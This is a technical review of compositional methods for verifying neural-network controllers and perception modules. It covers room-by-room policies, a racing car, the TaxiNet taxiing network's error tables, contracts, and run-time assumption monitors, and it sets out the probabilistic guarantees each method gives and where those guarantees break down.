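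#### Nine rooms with random disturbances

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, a method for continuous states. In the test, an agent has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms from bottom left to top right without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs every step. CLAPS breaks the task into short legs between small squares in the middle of the rooms. For each leg, it trains a network together with a neural certificate that bounds the chance of failure.

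The proven success probabilities of the legs ranged from 0.577 to 0.751. The best complete route has three legs, and its guarantee is

0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33.

Multiplying the bounds is valid because each certificate holds for every starting point in a leg's first square, and each leg ends in the square where the next begins. The researchers could not verify any bound for a single network trained for the whole route.

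A guarantee of 33 per cent is too low for any safety purpose, but the controller is probably much better than that. The simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues plot for the three policies never enter an unsafe area. The guarantee is low because it multiplies the bounds from three certificates, each of which is loose. The researchers also derived a formula that gives a tighter bound from a certificate. In one of their examples, it raises the bound for a leg from 0.99 to 0.99866, which would raise the overall guarantee for 50 such legs from 0.61 to 0.94.

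The proof assumes that the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise are known, so it does not cover a robot whose motors behave differently.

#### A racing car on any track

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the loss along the chain by proving that each part always succeeds. The experiments use a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car that measures its distance to the walls with 1,081 laser rays. Tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, ordinary left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns.

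Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which limit the car's position, direction and speed. The entry region that the researchers' program proposed is only 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with a speed of 2.4 metres per second. A verifier shows that a car starting anywhere in a segment's entry region reaches the exit region without hitting a wall. The exit region of every segment also lies inside the entry region of every other, so the car can complete any finite sequence of segments without hitting a wall.

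Verification took a long time even for these small regions. The verifier's approximation errors grow over time, so Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry region into 1,000 pieces for each of the four turns. Pieces took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. The total was about 36,500 hours, or 19 days if all 80 cores of their machine were always busy. For straights, which can have any length, they instead proved that the car keeps returning to a small set of positions and directions while moving forward.

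Splitting the task also helped training. None of the single networks trained on a full track completed a lap safely, even with up to 256 neurons per layer, while the networks in the split controller had at most 64. The guarantee depends on the model of the car and on the exact shapes of the segments, so a bend of 100 degrees would need its own proof.

### Learning a model of each room

CLAPS and the car study start from known equations of motion. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) assume only a map of how rooms connect and a simulator for what happens inside them. For each exit direction, their program trains a policy together with a small abstract model of the room, which a model checker can analyse. A planner then decides which policy to run in each room.

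The planner's model is small because its states record only which room the agent is in and which door it entered through. The door matters because a policy that works well from one door may fail from another. Each action is a choice of exit, and its probability of success comes from the abstract model.

The guarantee concerns a discounted value, in which a success after n steps counts as 0.99ⁿ. This value is never higher than the true probability of success. Let L be the average error of the abstract model's predictions for one step, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and T the average length of a run. The abstract model's value then differs from the true value by at most

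L · T / (1 − 0.99) = 100 · L · T.

The program estimates L and T from simulated steps, so the bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

In the experiments, an agent had to reach a distant goal while avoiding moving opponents, either on a grid or in the video game *Doom*, where it received images as input. The measured bounds on L were between 0.32 and 0.78. Even with the lowest of these and runs of a single step, the formula allows a difference of 32, but two values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The guarantee therefore gave no information about these controllers. For runs of 100 steps, L would have to be below 0.00001 to guarantee a difference of less than 0.1.

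Delgrange and colleagues also compared the predictions with simulation:

| Environment | Predicted value | Observed value | Share of runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.138 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.434 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.03 |
| *Doom*, 8 opponents | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.89 |
| *Doom*, 20 opponents | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.39 |

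The predictions for *Doom* were close, but the grid prediction with three lives was 43 times too high. The researchers call the grid predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the share of successful runs. But the predicted and observed values measure the same quantity, so they should be close. One possible cause of the error is that opponents move between rooms and lost lives stay lost, so a room's difficulty depends on more than which door the agent enters through.

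### Controllers that run side by side

Some learned controllers have to act at the same time, such as traffic lights at neighbouring intersections. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, train each one in a game against an opponent that controls its neighbours. The opponent may do anything that is consistent with the neighbours' own requirements. For two modules, the probability that both meet their requirements is at least

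v₁ · v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the probabilities that the two controllers can guarantee in their games.

The proof uses induction over time steps, much like the proof of Alur and Henzinger's circular rule. Multiplying is valid because, given the current states and actions, the modules' random changes in the next step are independent. Each controller must also be able to observe its neighbours' progress on their requirements. For the traffic lights, it observes whether a neighbour has fewer than 10 cars waiting, 10 to 20, or more than 20.

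Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Two robots had to swap places on a small grid without colliding. Sixteen rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at some point. Every queue at nine intersections had to stay at or below 20 cars for 100 steps. Training on a laptop took 10 minutes for each of the first two tasks and 100 minutes for the third. It was fast partly because the modules are identical, so they can all use the same trained policy.

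The theorem applies to the exact values of the games, but the training program only approximates them from samples. The success rates in the study come from simulated runs of the finished controllers, so they are estimates, not proven bounds. The product of the individual guarantees also falls as the network grows. If each room in the ring had a guarantee of 0.99, the bound for all sixteen would be 0.85.

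### After retraining one part

In the two-room example, suppose room two succeeds with probability 0.9 from the left and 0.6 from the right. An engineer retrains the controller for room one, changing its policy from A to B. The robot now gets out of room one with probability 0.98 instead of 0.95, but the overall probability of success falls from 0.81 to 0.798. The engineer therefore has to compute the new controller's exit probabilities and combine them with the summaries of the other rooms, rather than only check that it scores better in its own room. This takes little computation because those summaries remain valid.

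Those summaries remain valid only if they cover every way of entering the room. Suppose room two has ten equally likely entry points, and the robot always succeeds from nine of them and always fails from the tenth, for an average success rate of 0.9. If the retrained controller in room one always delivers the robot to the tenth point, room two's success rate drops to zero even though the room itself has not changed. The method of Delgrange and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem because it measures the abstract model's error on the states seen in training. Their theorem for the whole route requires training to cover every state that the agent later visits, and it contains a constant whose size they do not give. After retraining one room, an engineer would have to measure again how the agent enters the next.

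With entry and exit regions, as in CLAPS and the car study, the engineer has to prove only that the new network still takes the system from the entry region to the exit region with at least the old probability. If the new network needs a larger exit region, the next part must also be checked again.

When several kinds of segment share a component, retraining it can mean repeating more of the verification. The car has only two trained steering networks for its five kinds of segment. The network for ordinary right turns is also used on straights and, with its inputs and outputs mirrored, on left turns. Another network chooses between the two, and far from a corner it can misclassify a sharp turn as a straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the complete controller on every segment, so retraining the network for ordinary turns could mean repeating nearly all of the 36,500 hours of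 computation.

As with the earlier assume-guarantee rules, controllers that run side by side need no new check if a retrained neighbour still passes its own check. A change in the environment can invalidate results even without retraining. In the *Doom* experiments, raising the initial number of opponents from 8 to 20 cut the success rate of the same trained policies from 0.89 to 0.39. The measured error bounds applied only to the original rooms.

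## Case studies that replace a perception network with a simpler module

Most of the trained controllers discussed so far take a few numbers as input, such as a position and a speed, but a controller that steers by camera takes images. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) put the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits.

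There are too many possible camera images for a model checker to list, and nobody has an equation for the probability of each one. The image taken from a given spot depends on the sun, the weather, dirt on the lens and everything else in view. The network itself is easier to write down because it consists of known arithmetic, but this helps only if the analyst also knows which images it will receive.

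### Three responses

Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, distinguish three ways to deal with this.

The first approach is to model the sensor, either with equations or with a second trained network, and then verify the perception network on the images that the model can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a trained substitute for the camera, which turns the system's state and some random numbers into an observation. The program divides the starting states into cells and first runs simulations to look for a failure in each cell. For a proof, it computes bounds on the possible observations, then on the controller's actions and then on the next states. The proof covers a real camera only if the substitute can produce every image that matters. Watson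 and colleagues add that network verifiers can handle only networks of modest size.

The second response is a contract, a condition on the perception network's outputs that is enough to keep the rest of the system safe. A contract can give a non-probabilistic guarantee, but if the network sometimes violates the contract, the proof does not show how safe the system is.

The third is a probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate. The table's size does not depend on the network's size. An ordinary model checker can then compute the probability of failure.

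### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced TaxiNet with a simpler module, and several later studies build on their model.

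The model divides the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three classes. To build the error table, the researchers ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Network output: straight | Network output: left | Network output: right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (class 0) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
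| Left (class 1) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right (class 2) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. For a straight heading, the network is right with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The first row becomes one line of PRISM code, in which `he` is the true heading and `he_est` the estimate:

```
[] he=0 -> 0.675:(he_est'=0) + 0.304:(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(he_est'=2);
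```

A second table does the same for the position. The model draws the two errors independently, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call a simplification. A single table covering both position and heading would be more precise.

The network correctly classifies 96 per cent of left headings but only 52 per cent of right headings, possibly because of where the camera is mounted. It never put an aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line, but it classified 211 images with a right heading as left, and an aircraft in that situation turns even further right.

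#### Failure probabilities

The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the model, the value −1 means that a limit has been exceeded, so the two queries are

`P=? [ F cte=-1 ]` and `P=? [ F he=-1 ]`,

where `cte` ("cross-track error") is the position. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results for different run lengths N. For N = 4, a hand calculation from their published model gives a probability of about 0.009 that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and about 0.017 that it turns too far. A short run is enough for their purpose because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and the system only steers from one to the next.

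These figures assume that the entries in the table are exact. To allow for the limited number of images, the researchers used FACT, a model checker that computes a confidence interval for the failure probability from the counts. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, the plotted intervals for N = 4 reach no higher than about 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far. The basic check in PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for N = 30, while FACT could not get beyond N = 4 in two hours.

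The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. No image with a left heading produced the output "right", so the model assigns this error zero probability. But a network that makes the error once in a thousand images would have about a 12 per cent chance of making none in 2,101 independent images.

#### The effect of a run-time check

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a check that rejects suspicious images. They extracted patterns in the values of the network's internal neurons that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another image. After M rejections in a row, it hands over control, for example to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, so each new image in the model passes with probability 0.821. The model counts consecutive rejections and resets the count to zero when an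 image passes. It also replaces the old error table with one based only on the images that passed.

For N = 4, the same hand calculation gives a probability of about 0.004 for leaving the taxiway and 0.008 for turning too far, less than half the values without the check. The probability of a handover is very small in the model, partly because the model treats each new image as an independent draw. Under that assumption, three rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.006. But a second image taken a moment later from nearly the same spot would probably look much like the first. If 90 per cent of rejections were followed by another, the probability of three in a row would be 0.179 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.145.

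Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage. It began retraining the network based on the error tables. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis "average-case" rather than worst-case.

### Choosing the controller from the error table

The controller is fixed in the TaxiNet study, but DeepDECS, a method that Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses similar error tables to synthesise one. It leaves the controller's decisions open in the model and searches for ones that meet the requirements and give a good compromise between goals such as safety and speed. The controller can also react differently depending on whether the network's output passed a check.

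The TaxiNet counts show why this can help. The network output "left" for 4,360 images, but the aircraft was heading left in only 2,010 of them, or 46 per cent. In 2,139 others it was heading straight. A controller that always corrects to the right after this output therefore makes an unnecessary turn about half the time. A synthesis program that uses the table might choose to slow down or wait for another image instead, if the model includes those actions. The 46 per cent depends on how often each heading occurs, which changes with the controller. The model checker therefore has to recompute these frequencies for every candidate controller, using the rows of the table, which describe the network's errors for each true state.

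### Contracts for perception networks

#### The weakest assumption

A contract specifies what the network must do for the system to be safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived one for TaxiNet without using the network. They combined the controller with the model of the aircraft's motion and allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program then computed the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of true states and estimates that cannot lead to a failure.

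The program uses this assumption to extract a requirement for each true state. In a version with three positions, an aircraft on the right of the taxiway and heading right must turn left. Three estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one, "right, heading right", and two wrong ones, "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network may therefore give either wrong estimate without endangering the aircraft.

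According to the probabilities in the paper's PRISM listing, the network gives the correct estimate in this state 31 per cent of the time, but it gives one of the three acceptable estimates 74 per cent of the time. An engineer who tested only for correct estimates would greatly overstate the danger. The network still violates the requirement about a quarter of the time, so the proof fails for this network. Boeing is using these requirements to help specify what the network should do.

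The assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor. Since the system has no access to its true position, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version that uses only the estimates. For three positions, this version has seven states, compared with 99 for the combined controller and motion model. For 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 82 seconds to compute.

These sizes are small because, in the model, the aircraft starts at a known point and every command has exactly one effect, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft really is. Three positions and three headings give nine combinations, and the aircraft can safely be in seven of them, one for each state of the monitor. The monitor is therefore a form of dead reckoning. If wind or a slippery surface made a real aircraft move differently from the model, the monitor would lose track of it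 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

A monitor that often stops the aircraft is also of limited use. The probability that TaxiNet violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. With the probabilities in the listing, the monitor would stop the aircraft within two decisions about 8 per cent of the time. The combined failure probability in the five-band model is lower than this even after more steps, because the model with only three positions needs fewer wrong commands for the aircraft to leave the taxiway. The choice of grid can therefore affect the result as much as the quality of the network.

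#### Regions of similar inputs

The 2018 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed contracts about the network's inputs. A program groups training examples that are close together and have the same label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A network verifier tries to prove that the network gives every input in the region the group's label.

In one example, a car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract requires the brakes and vehicle to stop the car in time if the network outputs "red". The other requires the network to output "red" for every image in the proven regions for red lights. Together they imply that the car meets the stopping requirement for images in those regions. A weaker network contract that rules out only dangerous mistakes may be enough. For example, it might allow the network to mistake a green light for yellow but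 never a red light for green.

The experiment behind the proposal used a network with only five inputs from ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system, rather than images from a car. From about 2.7 million labelled inputs, the method found 177 regions that it could prove safe. In 125 of them, the network's advice is always right, while in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong answers.

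Such regions may cover very few of the camera images the car encounters. Fog or a different sun angle changes almost every pixel, which can move an image far from all the training examples even if a person would hardly notice the difference. The contract does not apply to images outside the regions, so the car needs a run-time guard that detects them and switches to a safe mode.

#### A bound on the error

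Another kind of contract limits how far the estimate can be from the truth. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the network's output as the true value plus an unknown error, so the verifier has to consider only the error, not the images. It bounds the error using conformal prediction, which ranks the errors on a set of test cases. With 99 test cases, for example, the next error is at most the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95 per cent, if the new case comes from the same source as the others. The bound can differ from state to state, so the verifier need not assume the largest error everywhere. The verifier then computes a set of states that contains the system's state with high confidence, and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states.

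### Separate tables for bright and dark

The first TaxiNet table mixes images from different lighting conditions. Watson and colleagues separated the images by lighting in 2025 and found that the network identified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. For each condition, they built a Markov chain and a single error table covering both position and heading.

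Their method summarises a period of fixed lighting. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities for one step. For a period of H steps, the program computes Pᴴ and takes two parts from it:

- A(s, s′), the probability of going from state s to state s′ without a failure
- b(s), the probability of failing on the way

Two periods in a row then have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because the aircraft either fails in the first period or survives it and fails in the second. This is the same principle as joining rooms by their exit probabilities.

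The table gives failure probabilities for two periods of 20 steps. The probability that the aircraft starts in the central band with a straight heading is at least 0.9, and the calculation makes worst-case assumptions about the remaining cases.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
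| Lighting drawn again at every step | Lighting drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row gives the result of the earlier approach, which uses a single table. The heading accuracies imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If 43 per cent of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average failure probability would be 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551, or about 0.33, close to the single table's 0.307. The single table gives a reasonable average, but its result is about ten times the correct value for a bright run and just over half the correct value for a dark one. An airport could use the separate results to restrict the system to daylight.

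Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds, and the program could then combine them in any order with almost no further computation. PRISM took 482 seconds to compute the same failure probabilities for a single sequence of 64 bright periods.

#### When the order is unknown

An engineer may not know in advance how the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for arbitrary sequences. Suppose a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states has two properties. If φ holds at the start of a period, the period fails with probability at most ε, and φ holds again at the end for the runs that survive. Then k periods in any order fail with probability at most

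1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In an example from the paper, a system has two working states. In each period, it fails with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so ε is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper uses 0.15, which is too low for this start. The probability of failure within two periods is then at most 1 − 0.83², or about 0.31.

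For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 0.10 for ten periods and 0.63 for a hundred. For arbitrary mixtures of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, and the bound for five periods is 0.84. Watson and colleagues say the bounds are not tight and that the probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

Another case study applies the method to a simulated racing car that estimates its position from 21 laser readings. The conditions here are the types of track segment. The probability of failure was 0.069 over four right turns in a row, 0.338 over four left turns, and zero over four straights. The car would therefore be much safer on a clockwise circuit, although this result assumes that the car always identifies the segment type correctly.

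### Intervals in place of fixed error rates

Two successors put a confidence interval around each entry in the error table. In one, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build an interval model from data and compute the worst-case failure probability with a model checker. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the old intervals. The guarantee combines two probabilities, for example "with 90 per cent probability, the intervals still apply, and if they do, the system is safe with probability at least 0.95". They tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

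*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the intervals while the system is running. A program tracks the possible probabilities of each true state, given the network's outputs so far, and blocks any action that is too likely to be unsafe.

In their worked example, there are two possible states, and the first has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. In the worst case, the new probability of the first state is

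0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54,

and in the best case it is 27/31, or about 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state and the required probability of safety is 0.6, the program blocks it. A program that used the middle of each interval would calculate 0.73 and allow the action.

The intervals have to be wide because, for 95 per cent confidence in a whole table with 15 states and 15 possible outputs, the simplest method needs about 99.98 per cent confidence in each of the 225 entries. Scarbro and Mangal tested their method on TaxiNet and three other tasks. The version with a full guarantee was practical only for the smaller models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models, but without the guarantee.

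### Representative images and persistent errors

An error table describes the system in use only if the test images resemble the images the camera will take. Giving each true state its own row helps because, as Scarbro and Mangal explain, a new controller may change how often the aircraft visits each state without changing the network's error rates within a state. But the states are coarse. TaxiNet's class "straight" covers every heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line, and the network probably makes more mistakes near the edges of this range than in the middle. If so, a controller that lets the aircraft swing from side to side would lead to a higher error rate than the table predicts, even in the same light.

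The confidence intervals are also valid only if the images are independent. For 7,035 independent images, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of 0.675 is about ±0.011. If the images came in groups of ten nearly identical frames from the same drive, they would contain about as much information as 704 independent images, and the interval would be about ±0.035.

#### Why persistence matters

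The Markov chain also assumes that the error at each step doesn't depend on whether the last estimate was wrong, and more test images cannot fix this. In practice, a shadow or a worn line that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that the standard model for tracking vehicles treats detections as independent over time, although detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated.

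Failures often take several errors in a row, and an error rate for single frames is not enough to calculate the risk of such a sequence. In the five-band TaxiNet model, an aircraft on the centre line needs at least three wrong commands to leave the taxiway. *The missing link* (2021) describes a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, calculates the wrong speed from these positions and turns left in front of it.

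Suppose a network is wrong in 10 per cent of frames. In the independent case, every frame has the same 0.1 chance of an error. In the persistent case, an error is followed by another with probability 0.9, so errors last ten frames on average. To keep the overall rate at 10 per cent, an error must then follow a correct frame with probability 1/90, because

0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.1.

A test on separate images would give the same error table in both cases. The probability that three particular frames in a row are all wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001 in the independent case and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 in the persistent one. The next table gives the probability of a failure during a run of 100 frames.

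| Wrong frames in a row that cause a failure | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.9999 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.53 |

The independent model can underestimate or overestimate the risk, depending on how well the rest of the system tolerates brief errors. If it takes five wrong frames in a row to cause a failure, the model underestimates the risk by a factor of about 600. If a single wrong frame is enough, it overestimates the risk, because persistent errors come in fewer, longer groups.

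*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle, but only up to about 75 per cent. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

Confidence intervals do not solve the problem. In the example, an interval around the error rate might run from 0.09 to 0.11, while the probability of an error immediately after another error is 0.9. A worst-case calculation that lets the rate vary within the interval at every step does not cover a value that high.

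#### Adding persistence to the model

One remedy is to add a variable to the model for whatever makes the errors persist. The separate tables for bright and dark do this for lighting, which stays the same for 20 steps. Within each period, however, the modelled errors are still independent, so the model doesn't capture the effect of a shadow or a worn line that lasts for several frames. Another remedy is to record whether the last estimate was wrong and use a different error table in each case. This at most doubles the number of states, which is manageable for a model as small as TaxiNet's. Collecting the data is harder, because the analyst needs labelled image sequences recorded at the rate the controller will use.

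Errors can also be correlated within a single frame, for example when poor light affects the estimates of position and heading together. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures the effect of ignoring such correlation in a system that estimates many features of a scene and returns a set of possible states meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. In simulations of events that corrupt several features at once, the calculated probability that the set contains the true state stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the correct value, but the sets were up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. This result is for separate scenes. In a closed loop, simultaneous errors in position and heading can also produce a wrong command that neither error would cause alone. A joint table like the one Watson and colleagues used accounts for this.

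## Whether guarantees hold outside the model, and what run-time checks add

A verified probability applies to the model. In the model of the two-cell corridor, the robot crashes with probability 0.109. If a wet floor doubles the real crash risk of driving fast from 0.1 to 0.2, the same robot with the same network crashes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208.

A model can differ from the world in more than its dynamics. The inputs may change, as when an aircraft using TaxiNet taxis in the dark. Modules may also affect each other in ways the model leaves out. In the controller and device example, suppose a weak battery causes the omitted warnings and also makes the device less reliable, so that half of the unwarned shutdowns fail rather than a tenth. The system then fails with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times the verified value. Separate tests of the device with a good battery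 would not reveal this.

The deployed software may also differ from the model. An engineer might compress the network after verification so that it fits on a small computer, and compression can change the selected action when two outputs are close. Or the controller might act on a sensor reading that is one step old.

A coarse grid of states can make a bound loose, but the bound still holds if the model covers everything that can happen within each cell. Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. The success probability they could prove rose from 0.036 with squares 1 unit wide to 0.695 with 0.75-unit squares and 0.9998 with 0.5-unit squares. The last figure needs caution, because their main results for the same square size range from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting point. A bound can be false if the model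 uses one representative point or one average error rate for a whole cell.

### What published guarantees assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines the assumptions behind proofs about cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. It defines an assumption as a link between the model and the world. If the model meets a requirement and all the assumptions hold, the real system meets it too. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, although the system may still be safe.

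Researchers selected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. They gave each assumption one or more labels and grouped the labels into four categories.

| Category | Typical subjects | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, how well it fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints | environment, human behaviour, faults, simulators | 19.0% |
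| Physical | starting states, limits of motors, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | noise, delays, recognition errors | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions were proportionally less common in safety guarantees than in guarantees about performance or whether a solution exists. Few papers stated any specific property of their neural networks, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. Many safety guarantees applied only to a particular set of starting states.

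These shares describe what researchers write down, and engineers may check different things in practice. Li and colleagues also warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broadest label, which covers how a model simplifies the system. They recommend that papers state how good the sensors must be and how the guarantee changes with worse sensors.

### Predicted and observed success rates

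Peper and colleagues used a model checker to bound the probability of success on the waypoint task between 0.58 and 1.00, then compared this range with simulated runs. They ran the system 1,000 times in each of several environments, some of which added a constant offset to the position estimates.

| Offset | Observed success rate | Confidence that the model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four sets of runs) | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
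| 2.45 | 0.505 | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 0.263 | 0.00 |
| 2.80 | 0.092 | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 0.025 | 0.00 |

In the original environment, the prediction was correct but conservative. With an offset of 3, the system failed in 97.5 per cent of runs, although verification had given an upper bound of 42 per cent on the failure probability.

The last column is the median, over all squares, of the probability that the new error rates lie within the model's intervals. This measure clearly detected the large shifts, but Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not conclusively classify those environments. The median is also not the probability that the whole model is valid. If each of the 576 squares independently had a 0.78 probability of being valid, the probability that all were valid would be practically zero.

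The model and the simulated system also use the same equations of motion, which are assumed to be known, so comparing them can reveal errors in the perception model but not in the equations. The same limitation applies when Katz and colleagues compare their collision bounds with simulations.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Data from the real system can test the equations as well, but rare failures need a great deal of it. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value for which this probability equals 0.05:

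p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. The trials must also represent the conditions of use, and after the network is retrained, the earlier trials no longer describe the system.

The same limit applies to single transitions in a model. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.0014 on the probability of that error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a common workaround of assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, about 3,000 samples without the transition are enough to rule it out with 95 per cent confidence.

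#### What separate tests save

Testing a system's modules separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a vehicle crashes only if its perception network misses an obstacle and its emergency brake also fails. If each failure has a probability below 0.001 and the two are independent, the probability of a crash is below one in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence overall takes about 3,700 trials of each module without a failure, or 7,400 in total, compared with about three million trials of the whole vehicle.

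Nearly all of the saving depends on the modules failing independently. Suppose both modules fail only in heavy fog, which occurs 1 per cent of the time, and each then fails with probability 0.1. Each module's overall failure rate is still 0.001, but both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times the calculated limit. Without assuming independence, separate tests show only that the crash probability is below 0.001.

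An engineer can measure how often the brake fails when the network has missed an obstacle, instead of assuming that the two fail independently. Disabling the network makes such trials easy to produce, but they are representative only if they include the conditions, such as fog, in which the network would normally miss obstacles.

Peper and colleagues reduce the data they need in a similar way. They collected 200 position estimates in each of the 576 squares, 115,200 in total, and computed the rest of each run from the known equations. This again assumes that errors do not persist from one step to the next.

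### Monitoring the assumptions

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether an assumption of the verification still holds, so that the system can switch to a backup controller or ask for help. TaxiNet's check for suspicious images is one example. A proof usually has several assumptions, and Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a way to combine their monitors:

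1. The engineer verifies the system under explicit assumptions.
2. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The engineer calibrates it on recorded data, so that an output of 0.8 means the assumption holds about 80 per cent of the time.
3. A formula combines the outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies.

Suppose the guarantee depends on two assumptions, which hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If they are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If they are not, the probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.75, which is impossible because the assumptions cannot both hold more often than the less likely one does.

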